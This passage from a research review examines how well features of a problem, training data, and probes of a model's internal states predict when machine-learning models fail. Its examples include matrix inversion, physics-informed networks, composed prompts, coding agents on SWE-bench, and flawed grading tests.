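| Positive Laplace | 14.3 | 98.3 | 17 | 50 | 58 |
| Laplace | 14.1 | 99.5 | 26 | 45 | 49 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 190 | 5,293 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The semicircle-trained model inverted 81% of the semicircle matrices but only 1% of the positive ones, whose condition numbers are the same apart from sampling error. It inverted 18% of the uniform matrices, which are better conditioned. A model trained on the positive matrices inverted 84% of them, so they are not harder in themselves. That model inverted 0% of the ordinary semicircle matrices.

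Charton does not compare these scores with a condition-number cut, but we can estimate what such a cut would have forecast from the percentiles. At least 90% of the matrices in each of the top three rows have condition numbers below 62, the cut from the original inversion test. That cut was for a different model, so fitting a new one is fairer. Interpolating between the percentiles, we find that a cut of about 27 would match the 81% success rate on semicircle matrices. The same cut would forecast about 81% on the positive semicircle matrices and 86% on the uniform ones. Moving the cut would not help, because any cut forecasts the same success rate for two sets with the same condition numbers.

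The condition number still matters for models with more varied training. The uniform-trained model's accuracy falls from 76% at the top of the table to 2% at the bottom, never increasing as the 90th percentile of the condition number rises. Rarity in training could explain some of that fall, but results from another of Charton's models suggest that it can't explain all of it. The model trained on Marchenko–Pastur matrices, most of them ill-conditioned, inverted only 16% of new matrices from the same distribution. It inverted 85% of the positive semicircle matrices, which are much better conditioned, even though it had not trained on them.

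Both results can be true if the condition number determines which answers pass only when the model's relative errors are similar across matrices. On an unfamiliar kind of matrix, the relative error is probably large, so the answer fails even if the matrix is well-conditioned. Charton does not report how far the failed answers were from the true inverses, which would test this explanation.

### The edge-case hypothesis

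Charton ran the symmetric experiment to find out why some training sets produce more robust models. On eigenvalues, the models that generalised best to unfamiliar matrices had trained on the Laplace and Gaussian distributions, which include very large eigenvalues. Perhaps a good training set contains many edge cases for the task. In matrix inversion, the edge cases are matrices with large condition numbers. If the hypothesis were right, the model trained on the uniform distribution, whose matrices had the smallest and least varied condition numbers, should have generalised worst, and models trained on Laplace and Marchenko–Pastur matrices should have done well.

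The results refuted it. Averaged over the seven test sets, the uniform-trained model scored 54%, the Gaussian-trained model 53% and the Laplace-trained model 56%. The Marchenko–Pastur model, whose training data had by far the widest range of condition numbers, scored 3% or less on every test set that included negative eigenvalues. The Laplace-trained model did slightly better than the others on the worst-conditioned sets, so edge cases may help a little there. Charton adds that the findings on symmetric inversion need confirmation. If they hold, a developer can't improve a model's generalisation just by adding training matrices with the property that predicts its failures.

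### A coefficient that predicts failed training

Researchers found a feature that causes physics-informed neural networks to fail, but the failures it predicts depend on the training method. Such a network takes a position x and a time t and outputs u(x, t), the value of the solution to one differential equation. Training needs no solved examples. It penalises the network for violating the equation at chosen points, called collocation points, and for missing the known starting and boundary values. An instance here is a whole equation, and a failure means training ended with a wrong solution.

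Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, studied several simple equations, including the convection equation

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

which describes a shape moving at a constant speed β. If the shape starts as sin x, the exact solution is sin(x − βt). Conventional finite-difference methods, which step the solution forward on a grid, have no particular trouble with such problems, as *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) notes. The neural networks did well only when β was small. Their average relative error was 75% at β = 20, 90% at 30 and 96% at 40.

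Krishnapriyan and colleagues changed β while keeping the network and training method the same, so β was a cause of the failures. But the network could represent the solution. When they trained it first on a small β and then raised β in steps to the target, starting each step from the previous step's weights, the errors fell to 1.0%, 2.0% and 5.3%. In a similar test on a reaction-diffusion equation, they solved one short time interval after another instead of the whole period at once. This cut the error from 93.5% to 2.4% in one of the harder settings, with the same total number of collocation points. An evaluator who had learned from the ordinary networks to expect failure above β = 10 would have wrongly predicted that the networks trained in steps would fail too.

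### Rival explanations of the coefficient

Researchers still disagree about why a large coefficient makes training fail. *Challenges in Training PINNs* (Rathore, Lei and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to poor conditioning of the training process rather than of the equation's solution. The training loss is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so common optimisers make slow progress. Rathore and colleagues prove that an ill-conditioned differential operator produces an ill-conditioned loss. On a convection problem with a coefficient that researchers consider hard, the optimiser Adam reached an error of 6.0% at best. Following Adam with L-BFGS, which corrects for the uneven steepness, reduced the error to 0.42%.

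Xu and colleagues argue that single precision makes L-BFGS stop too early. They tried 2,000 random starting points for the convection equation in single precision, and all of them failed. When they resumed a stalled run in double precision, its error dropped steeply without the loss rising first, which is good evidence that the stalled network was not trapped in a separate valley of the loss. They also solved the equation at β = 100 using double precision.

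*Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) compares the precision remedy with a rival one, changing one factor at a time and reusing the same random starting points. A run succeeded if its relative error was below 5%. At β = 50, switching the standard network to double precision raised the number of successes from zero to one out of five. The rival remedy combines a different architecture with a penalty for disagreement between overlapping predictions for the same point. It succeeded on two starting points in single precision and three in double. The new architecture never succeeded on this problem without the penalty, so the penalty accounts for the rival remedy's successes.

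These counts understate the effect of double precision, because several errors were just above the tolerance. For four of the five starting points, double precision cut the standard network's error on the convection equation from at least 80% to about 8% or less. On a reaction equation, the double-precision errors ranged from 4.2% to 6.5%, so only one run passed at 5% but all five would have passed at 7%. None of the single-precision runs would have passed at either tolerance. He and Yuan found that the overall ranking of methods was stable for tolerances from 3% to 7%, but the apparent benefit of double precision alone depends heavily on the tolerance.

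If early stopping is the cause, a stricter stopping rule should also help. In a separate set of runs, He and Yuan tightened the rule a hundredfold. The median error fell from 101% to 72% in single precision and from about 100% to 31% in double, but successes stayed at one in five for both. The program in these runs restarted the optimiser repeatedly, so the test did not reproduce the exact conditions Xu and colleagues described.

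*PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) offers a third explanation, that the network satisfies the equation at the collocation points but violates it between them. It reports that high-precision training can still fail this way. In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied both β and the number of collocation points and found two kinds of failure. At large β, training often could not satisfy the equation even at the collocation points. With too few points, training satisfied the equation there but produced a wrong solution overall. The same coefficient can therefore predict failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

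Wang and colleagues also compared five training methods. With ordinary L-BFGS, training began to fail at a β of about 25. Imposing the equation as a constraint instead of a penalty raised this threshold to about 50. None of the five methods eliminated the failures. A larger β still meant a harder problem, but an evaluator would have to find the threshold again for each method.

### Tasks that fail when they share a prompt

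Large language models sometimes fail on a task only because other tasks share the prompt. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts and put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them, unchanged, in one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points when ten questions shared a prompt. The researchers measured the baseline with fresh attempts, so lucky successes during selection did not inflate the drop.

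Performance usually fell most on the tasks for which the model wrote the most reasoning when it saw them alone. Li and colleagues labelled the tasks so that they could count the reasoning tokens used on each. In a prompt with k tasks, the open models used about kᵐ times as many tokens on a task as when it was alone, with a median m of −0.54. With ten tasks, each therefore gets about 29% of its usual reasoning. The reasoning shrinks by roughly the same factor on long and short tasks, and Li and colleagues argue that the short ones normally get more than they need.

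Long reasoning might instead be a sign that a task is difficult and that any disturbance would lower accuracy on it. To test the effect of shorter reasoning, Li and colleagues gave the open models one task at a time and cut off the reasoning at about the length it had reached in the shared prompt. Tasks with long reasoning again tended to lose the most accuracy, so shorter reasoning is enough to produce the pattern without other tasks in the prompt. However, cutting off the reasoning abruptly lowered accuracy more than the shared prompt did, so the two conditions are not equivalent. Giving every task in a shared prompt its full reasoning would show whether the other tasks also lower accuracy in some other way.

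A list of fragile tasks carries over well to new prompts but poorly to new models. Within one model, the accuracy drops at different prompt sizes had an average correlation of 0.81, after correction for measurement noise. Between models, the correlation was only 0.24, though it was 0.56 for two Qwen3 models with the same training recipe.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict fragility from the text of a task. They fitted a separate linear predictor for each model and used its forecasts to decide how many tasks to put in each prompt, grouping robust tasks together and leaving fragile ones alone or in small groups. This saved 31% of tokens on average, and the average loss of accuracy was at most half a percentage point on any dataset. The results for Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond were much worse.

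| How the questions were grouped | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 89.5% | 689 |
| Six at random | 88.7% | 564 |
| By measured fragility | 89.2% | 521 |
| By predicted fragility | 87.6% | 686 |

Random groups of six beat the predictor on both accuracy and tokens saved. The loss of about two points is roughly four of the 196 questions, so chance may account for some of it, but the predictor also saved almost no tokens. Grouping by measured fragility worked well, which suggests that some questions are fragile for Claude Opus 5 and that the predictor could not recognise them from the text. This predictor had fewer trials to learn from than those for the open models. The model's greater ability may not explain the poor result, because the method also saved less than 3% of tokens on these questions for three of the seven open models.

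### Tests that separate causes from correlates

Four kinds of test can help to show whether a feature causes failure:

1. Change the feature and keep everything else the same. The failure rate should change if the feature is a cause. Keeping the feature fixed and changing something else, as Charton did with the signs of the eigenvalues, can reveal other causes.
2. Change the training data or the number precision and keep the test problems the same. If the failures disappear, the problem alone did not make them unavoidable.
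3. Write down the prediction before running the test. This prevents researchers from choosing whichever feature happens to fit the results.
4. Try the prediction on a new model.

Recording a prediction in advance only helps if the experiment also collects the data needed to check it. He and Yuan registered their 5% tolerance and their definitions of several types of failure before the main runs, but their software left out two of the registered conditions, and 41 of the 87 runs in that analysis had no optimiser logs. So they could only describe the types of failure, not test what caused them.

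The table shows which tests the main studies of each view have run.

| View | Feature changed alone | Training or precision changed | Prediction made first | New model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of the problem | For equation coefficients, but not for condition numbers | Yes | Only the edge-case hypothesis, which failed | Yes, of the same design |
| Learned procedure | Yes, with chosen patterns of carries | Yes, with new bases and training mixes | Yes, for the amount of training data needed | Yes |
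| Familiarity | Yes, in small models | Yes, in small models | Yes, from a theory of how language models learn | Yes, with smaller effects |
| Length of the computation | Yes, with puzzles of different sizes | Yes, with extra training on multiplication | No, researchers fitted the curves afterwards | Yes, with very different limits |
| Graded demands | No, researchers compared existing questions | No | Yes, on benchmarks held back from the assessor | Yes, with a new assessor for each model |

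To test whether a high condition number causes failures, one could split a symmetric matrix into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, move only the eigenvalue smallest in magnitude towards zero without changing its sign, and put the matrix back together. The model should have seen many nearly singular matrices in training, so that rarity could not explain the result. If failures still increased with the condition number, that would be strong evidence that it was a cause.

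The most convincing result for the learned-procedure view would be correctly predicting, before training a model in a new number base, the exact wrong answers it would give. The prediction would also have to specify the training mix, because the rule for exact GCD answers stopped holding when every GCD became equally common in the training data.

The evidence on familiarity is already strong for small models, where researchers changed the training data and kept the test matrices the same. A similar experiment would train two language models on the same text but add many examples of a rare cipher to one model's training data. If that model did better than the other on the rare cipher but not on equally complex ones, familiarity would be the cause.

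Adding irrelevant symbols to a prompt could help settle the dispute about length, because it lengthens the prompt without adding steps to the task. If small attention errors build up over a long context, as Raju and Netrapalli propose, accuracy should fall. A limit on the number of reasoning steps would not cause this drop.

Graded demands have the least evidence that they cause failures. ADeLe's weaker predictions on new benchmarks could mean that its assessors had seen too few combinations of demands, or that the demand scores partly stand in for other features of the old benchmarks. Rewriting questions would help distinguish these explanations. In the example about drug doses, a tester could replace the unusual drug with a familiar one and keep the arithmetic the same. If the demand for medical knowledge was causing the failures, models that lacked the knowledge should improve, while those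 that failed because of the arithmetic should not.

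## How much of failure is settled by the problem and how much by the run

A language model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, because it usually picks its words partly at random. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues in which hidden tests grade the model's code. An agent (a language model that works in steps and uses tools) attempted two of these tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. These rates show which task is harder, but no property of either task predicts which of its ten runs will fail.

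All five views explain failure through the problem, the training data or the learned procedure, none of which changes between runs. Researchers disagree about how much failure these factors leave unexplained and whether signals from inside the model can predict the rest.

### The best possible forecast from the problem alone

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on half of its instances and 90% of the time on the other half. An ideal predictor forecasts these rates. In a random pair of one failure and one success, the failure comes from the hard half with probability 0.9, and the success comes from the easy half with probability 0.9. Both are true in 81% of pairs, and the predictor ranks those pairs correctly. In another 18%, both runs come from the same half, so their forecasts tie and the pair counts as half correct. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

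The predictor's mean squared error can't fall below 0.09 either, because an outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both halves. The predictor gives two runs of the same instance equal forecasts, so it does no better than chance at predicting which one will fail.

The table shows how this ceiling moves. The model fails half of all runs in every row.

| Failure rates | Highest AUROC | Lowest mean squared error | Share of variance between instances |
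|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0%, half 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 16% |
| All 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0% |

A problem-based predictor has no useful information in the last row but can be perfect in the first. A model that always writes its most probable token belongs in the first row because it gives the same answer to the same matrix every time.

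The last column comes from a standard identity. If pᵢ is the failure rate of instance i and p̄ is the average rate, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term on the right is the variation due to differences between instances, and the second is *run-level variation*. An AUROC of 0.84, which ADeLe's assessors reached on familiar tasks, could be close to the best achievable on one set of questions and mediocre on another. An evaluator has to run the model repeatedly on the same questions to find out which.

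### Hard tasks and failing runs

Several published systems monitor an agent's run and predict whether it will fail, with reported AUROCs often between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that these systems mostly detect which tasks are hard. They collected public records in which the same model had attempted the same task several times: about 80,000 runs by three Llama-3 models, 67,000 by Qwen3-Coder-480B, 6,800 by 17 models in ten domains, and 10,000 by two models on 500 SWE-bench tasks.

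They then calculated the AUROC in two ways. The pooled AUROC compares failures with successes from the whole collection, whereas the within-task AUROC compares only runs by the same model on the same task. The two are related by

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task,

where w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same model and task. (In collections with several models, the cross-task pairs also include runs of one task by different models.) In these collections w was always below 0.07%, mainly because two random runs rarely share a task when there are thousands of tasks.

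The small weight doesn't prove that the published systems detect only difficulty, because a system that could recognise failing runs would also rank them correctly against successes on other tasks. The evidence has to come from the within-task results, which this table gives for the Llama-3 runs.

| What the predictor knows | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.64 | 0.52 |
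| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Nothing about the run, only how often the model fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The predictor in the last row easily beats the others on the pooled measure, though it uses no data from the run it is predicting. The signal within tasks grows as the agent works. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.60 even in a fixed group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so the growth is not only due to short runs dropping out of the later rows.

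For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first twenty turns. Among the 17 models in the mixed collection, it was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, but if the pattern holds, early warning signs will be hardest to find in the most capable agents.

Published systems did no better early in a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and matched its reported pooled AUROC of 0.80 on complete runs, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51. They also found that the designers' test leaked information, because it made forecasts a quarter of the way through each run, and finding that point requires the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is working. Automata scored 0.63 at that point and 0.57 after a similar but fixed number of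 turns. Using final length alone as the predictor scored 0.61.

As a first estimate, about 70% of the variance in outcomes in the 17-model collection was between model-task pairs, and about 30% was between runs of the same pair. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the task rather than the particular model, since the two models' success rates on the 500 shared SWE-bench tasks had a correlation of 0.86. But in ten attempts at each task, one model had both successes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%.

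With few runs per task, the ceiling is easy to overestimate. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use outside coding, forecasting each run from its task's observed failure rate gave a median AUROC of 0.95 with four runs per task. Leaving out the run being forecast reduced this to 0.86. The higher figure is inflated because each run is included in the failure rate used to forecast it. Counting it this way would give an AUROC of about 0.77 even if every run were a coin flip. The lower figure is probably too low, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a task's failure rate.

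### A forecast made before the agent starts

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model to past results, then trained a linear model to predict a task's difficulty from its text and from a language model's ratings of it. This let them forecast results on tasks no agent had tried. Their predictor reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that it used only static properties of the task, yet came close to the range reported for systems that watch the agent.

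The predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 had access to the reference solution and the hidden tests, which someone with a new bug to fix would not have. With ratings based only on the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.786. The test also mixed strong and weak agents, so a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate already scored 0.718. On two benchmarks held back from training, the best predictors reached 0.70 and 0.74.

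Better problem features could still improve predictions. Ge and colleagues got 0.945 from a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those it was supposed to predict. That figure therefore overstates the best achievable score, but the best achievable score is probably still higher than what current features reach.

### Reading the model before it answers

A problem's difficulty depends on who is solving it, which is a reason to look inside the model. A feature such as question length is only an indirect measure of how hard a problem is for a given model, and the model's internal state might provide a direct one. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a network computes internally.

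*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared probes directly with problem features. The probes read the model's state after it had processed the question but before it wrote anything. The table gives the AUROC for predicting success. Depending on the row, success means that the model's most probable answer was right, the most common of five answers was right, or at least one of five was right.

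| Model and task | Success measured by | Probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Most probable answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | Most common of five | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | Most common of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, coding | Any of five | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
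| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding | Any of five | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes usually predicted failure better than word frequencies and length did, sometimes by a lot. They also predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures on competition problems better than the problems' difficulty for school students did. But word frequencies and length are weak baselines, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not compare the probes with demand levels or with features chosen for a particular kind of problem. The linear probe also became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer, although a more flexible probe still had an AUROC of 0.76 at the high reasoning setting.

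In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used probes to predict which damaged prompts a model would fail on. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, at rates from 10% to 100%, and tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A probe of the first layer had an average AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 16% to 33% of the failures.

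However, Garg and Beck combined prompts with different amounts of damage, so the probe could have done well partly by detecting how badly each prompt was damaged. In small models trained on number sequences, they controlled for this and still predicted failure, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.95. That method requires comparing the damaged prompt with the undamaged prompt, which a user would not normally have.

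Neither study shows that probes can get past the ceiling. Before the model writes its first token, its internal state depends only on the prompt, so it is the same on every run. A probe of that state may measure very well how hard the problem is for that model, but its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. Garg and Beck's models also always wrote their most probable token, so their experiment had no run-level variation.

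### Reading the model while it answers

Once the model has started writing, its internal states differ from run to run, so a probe could in principle tell a good run from a bad one. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicted success after four tokens, using 256 attempts by a small DeepSeek reasoning model at each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.85 when pooled across all problems, close to the original result. Within individual problems, measured on the 22 that had enough successes and failures, its AUROC was 0.496, where 0.5 is chance.

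A forecast that ignored the text and used only the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.98. Bulut found a similar effect in 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1, where this kind of forecast scored 0.87 even though most problems had only one other attempt. Many published probes score between 0.79 and 0.95, so scores in that range don't show that a probe has detected anything about the run.

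Bulut did find some information about individual runs. A new probe trained to ignore differences between problems reached an AUROC of 0.56 after 32 tokens. On three of the 22 problems, probes fitted to each problem separately scored between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. Failures were rare on these three problems, and on two of them the failed answers were much shorter than the correct ones, apparently because the model had skipped its reasoning.

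Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got similar results for agents. Their probes averaged a within-task AUROC of 0.51 during the first ten turns. For one of the two models, they had enough data to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or higher.

Token probabilities are easier to obtain than internal states because some companies provide them with a model's output. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how uncertain a model is at each point in its reasoning, and describes two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, so its uncertainty in the first part of the reasoning predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole. In the other kind, persistent uncertainty, measuring over the whole reasoning predicts failure better.

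Thoria and colleagues classed 14 of 23 combinations of model and test as committed and nine as persistent, and report that 20 matched their predictions. That count overstates the evidence, because they classed a combination as committed only if the early part predicted better, so those 14 were bound to match. The early part's average advantage was also small (0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1), even after they picked the best of several cut-off points. They used only one answer per question in this test, so it can't separate hard questions from bad runs.

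The second experiment compared uncertainty within one answer with agreement across 15 answers to the same question. It measured *PR-AUC*, roughly the average share of true failures among the flagged cases as the predictor flags more cases. Uncertainty scored about 0.42 and agreement about 0.78. Agreement describes how a model handles a question over many runs, so its higher score again suggests that failure depends more on the problem than on the run. However, agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Combining the two signals raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but with only 198 questions these gains could be due to chance.

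### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors in a different way. They ask each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Variance accounts for the inconsistent part of the error.

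This share differs from how much success varies between runs. Suppose a model answers a four-option question and never picks the right option. None of its squared error is inconsistent if it always picks the same wrong option, but a third is if it spreads its choices evenly over the three wrong ones. A problem-based predictor could forecast failure perfectly in both cases, because the model fails every time. If the model is instead right half the time and otherwise picks one particular wrong option, half of its squared error is inconsistent, and the problem doesn't determine whether it will fail on a given run.

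Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The inconsistent share was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Because those questions are also harder, Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more inconsistent but about equally accurate. A long run therefore seems to make a model's answer less predictable without making failure much more likely. That fits the agent study, where the length of the run so far predicted failure within a task no better than chance (AUROC 0.50).

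Among the Qwen3 models, the inconsistent share fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that rise was noisy. If success rates follow the same pattern, problem features will predict larger models' failures well on easy questions and less well on hard ones. Checking this would require calculating the variance in success separately from the variance in answers.

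### Failures caused by the grader

Some recorded failures are correct answers that the grader rejected. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4%).

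In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.

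The 59.4% is a share of difficult problems, not of failures. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 of the 500 problems. If it failed all 82 flawed ones, they would be 86% of its failures. The true share is probably lower because models pass some flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included memorized information from the relevant release notes.

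A flawed test rejects the same kind of solution on every run, so the problem looks hard in the statistics. This increases the variance between instances and makes failure seem more predictable from the problem. Ge and colleagues' predictor improved on this same benchmark when it had information about the tests and the reference solution, and some of that improvement may have come from detecting tests that require behavior the description leaves out. Those forecasts would be accurate, but they wouldn't measure what the agent can do.

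### An experiment to measure the proportions

An evaluator could measure the split between problem and run by running one fixed model several times on each of a large set of instances. Two runs per instance are enough for a first estimate. The run-level variance is half the share of instances on which the two runs disagree. In the example with failure rates of 10% and 90%, the runs would disagree on 18% of instances, so the run-level variance is 0.09. The total variance is 0.25, so 36% of it comes from the run and 64% from differences between instances.

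With 20 or more runs per instance, the evaluator could also estimate each instance's failure rate and test how much of the variation in these rates each view explains. This would mean fitting the rates to the condition number for matrices, and to length and demand levels for written questions. The evaluator could also use these runs to test probes and token probabilities fairly, counting them as run-level signals only if they separate successes from failures on the same instance.

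Repeating the experiment with other models would show how much of the difficulty is common across models. The evaluator should also have people regrade a random sample of successes and failures, because repeated runs can't distinguish a hard problem from a faulty test. For coding agents, large public collections of repeated runs already exist, so regrading is the main work left.

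## What failure prediction offers for evaluation

A failure predictor can be useful even if it misses some failures. It can help an evaluator decide which instances a model should handle, estimate how well the model will do for different users, and choose which tests to run next. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their assessors to choose between models, reject risky questions and identify safe operating areas. Each use depends on its own assumptions, so a predictor that is good enough for one may be unsuitable for another.

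### Refusing or rerouting risky instances

The most direct use of failure prediction is to withhold instances on which the model will probably fail. A user of Charton's inversion model could withhold every matrix with a condition number above 62. The counts below are derived from the percentages Charton published.

| Condition number | Matrices | Correct | Failed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
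| Below 62 | 44,616 | 44,055 | 561 | 98.7% |
| Above 62 | 5,384 | 445 | 4,939 | 8.3% |
| All | 50,000 | 44,500 | 5,500 | 89.0% |

The rule flags 5,384/50,000 = 10.8% of the matrices, and the model fails on most of these. On the remaining matrices the failure rate is 561/44,616 = 1.3%, compared with 11% on the full set. Withholding the same number of matrices at random would leave the rate at 11%.

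The user still needs an answer for the withheld matrices, and here an ordinary linear-algebra library can provide one. If a failure causes a loss L, and using a reliable alternative adds a loss c, the user should reroute an instance when its probability of failure is above c/L. If a wrong inverse is 20 times as bad as the extra library call, the threshold is 5%, and the cut at 62 is roughly right. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and even a typical matrix below the cut should go to the library. This calculation uses probabilities, so the predictor has to be well calibrated as well as good at ranking.

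For matrices, the multiplication check that Charton mentions is a better option. It takes 125 multiplications of single numbers for a five-by-five matrix, and it would also catch the 561 failures that the rule misses. Prediction is more useful when checking takes a lot of work, for example when an expert has to read every answer. If the expert had time to read only 10.8% of the answers, choosing them with a predictor as good as this one would find 89.8% of the failures, compared with 10.8% if they were chosen at random.

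Nobody has found a single feature that works this well for language models in general, but weaker predictors can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to route questions between models, and matched the accuracy of the expensive option at 70% lower cost. They identify the reliability of the probes as the bottleneck where routing failed.

An easier method is to ask the model to predict its own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most models' estimates separated the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. A model that followed its own estimates would therefore attempt too many tasks. An evaluator could correct for the overestimation by comparing past estimates with past results.

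Rerouting to another language model helps little if both fail on the same instances. The two models that repeatedly attempted the SWE-bench tasks mostly struggled with the same ones, so switching between them would help with few of the hardest tasks.

### Estimating accuracy for different users

A user whose problems differ from the test problems can estimate the model's accuracy without running it again. Suppose 40% of a user's matrices have condition numbers above 62. If the success rates in the table still apply, the expected accuracy is

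0.6 × 98.7% + 0.4 × 8.3% ≈ 63%,

which is far below the published 89%. The user only needs to compute the condition numbers of their own matrices.

The estimate assumes that the success rate within each group stays the same. This can fail if the new matrices' condition numbers are distributed differently within a group. The model's few successes above the cut are probably concentrated just above it, so a user whose matrices mostly have condition numbers around 70 will get better results than estimated, and a user with condition numbers in the thousands will get worse results. Dividing the range into more groups reduces this problem.

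More groups will not help if the new matrices differ in some other way. In Charton's symmetric experiment, reweighting by condition number would have forecast equal accuracy on two sets of matrices where one model's actual accuracy differed by 80 percentage points. The best protection is to test the model on a small sample from the new population. If the true accuracy is 63%, a test of 100 matrices has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a score of 40% would be strong evidence that the assumption is wrong.

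*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they account for the chance involved in selecting the benchmark's questions. But those margins do not cover a change in the mix of questions, such as the user's 40% of badly conditioned matrices.

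NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each question, and demonstrates it with the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. As with item response theory, these difficulties aren't available for a new user's questions. Difficulty labels from the question writers would be available, but on GPQA-Diamond they were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who wants to reweight results for new users needs a feature that anyone can measure in advance and that predicts failure.

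### Designing tests and reporting the results

A random sample often has too few of the instances on which a model fails. The standard error of a reweighted estimate shows how much this matters. If group g makes up a share w of the new population, the model's success rate in that group is a, and the test includes n instances from it, then

standard error = √(sum over groups of w²a(1 − a)/n).

Suppose an evaluator can run only 100 tests and wants to estimate accuracy for the user in the example. A random sample from Charton's distribution would include about 11 matrices above the cut, and the standard error would be 3.4 percentage points. Testing 50 matrices from each side of the cut would reduce it to 1.8 points. A random sample would need about 350 matrices to reach the same standard error.

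The plain average of such a test would be about 53%, which is the accuracy for a user whose matrices are split equally by the cut. An evaluator who samples evenly should therefore report the success rate for each group so that readers can apply their own weights.

Instances near the point where a model starts to fail are the most useful for locating that point. If success follows a logistic curve, an instance with success probability p gives information about the curve's location in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so one instance at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%. The evaluator should still spread some tests across the whole range, because testing only near the expected threshold would miss unexpected failures on easy instances.

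A published curve should also show how many cases are behind each part. *How to game the METR plot* criticises METR's time-horizon results because only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range that contained the leading models' horizons during 2025. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 14 independent tasks, its success rate has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The critic could count the tasks because METR had published details of each one. After revising its collection of tasks, METR (2026) wrote that the process had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

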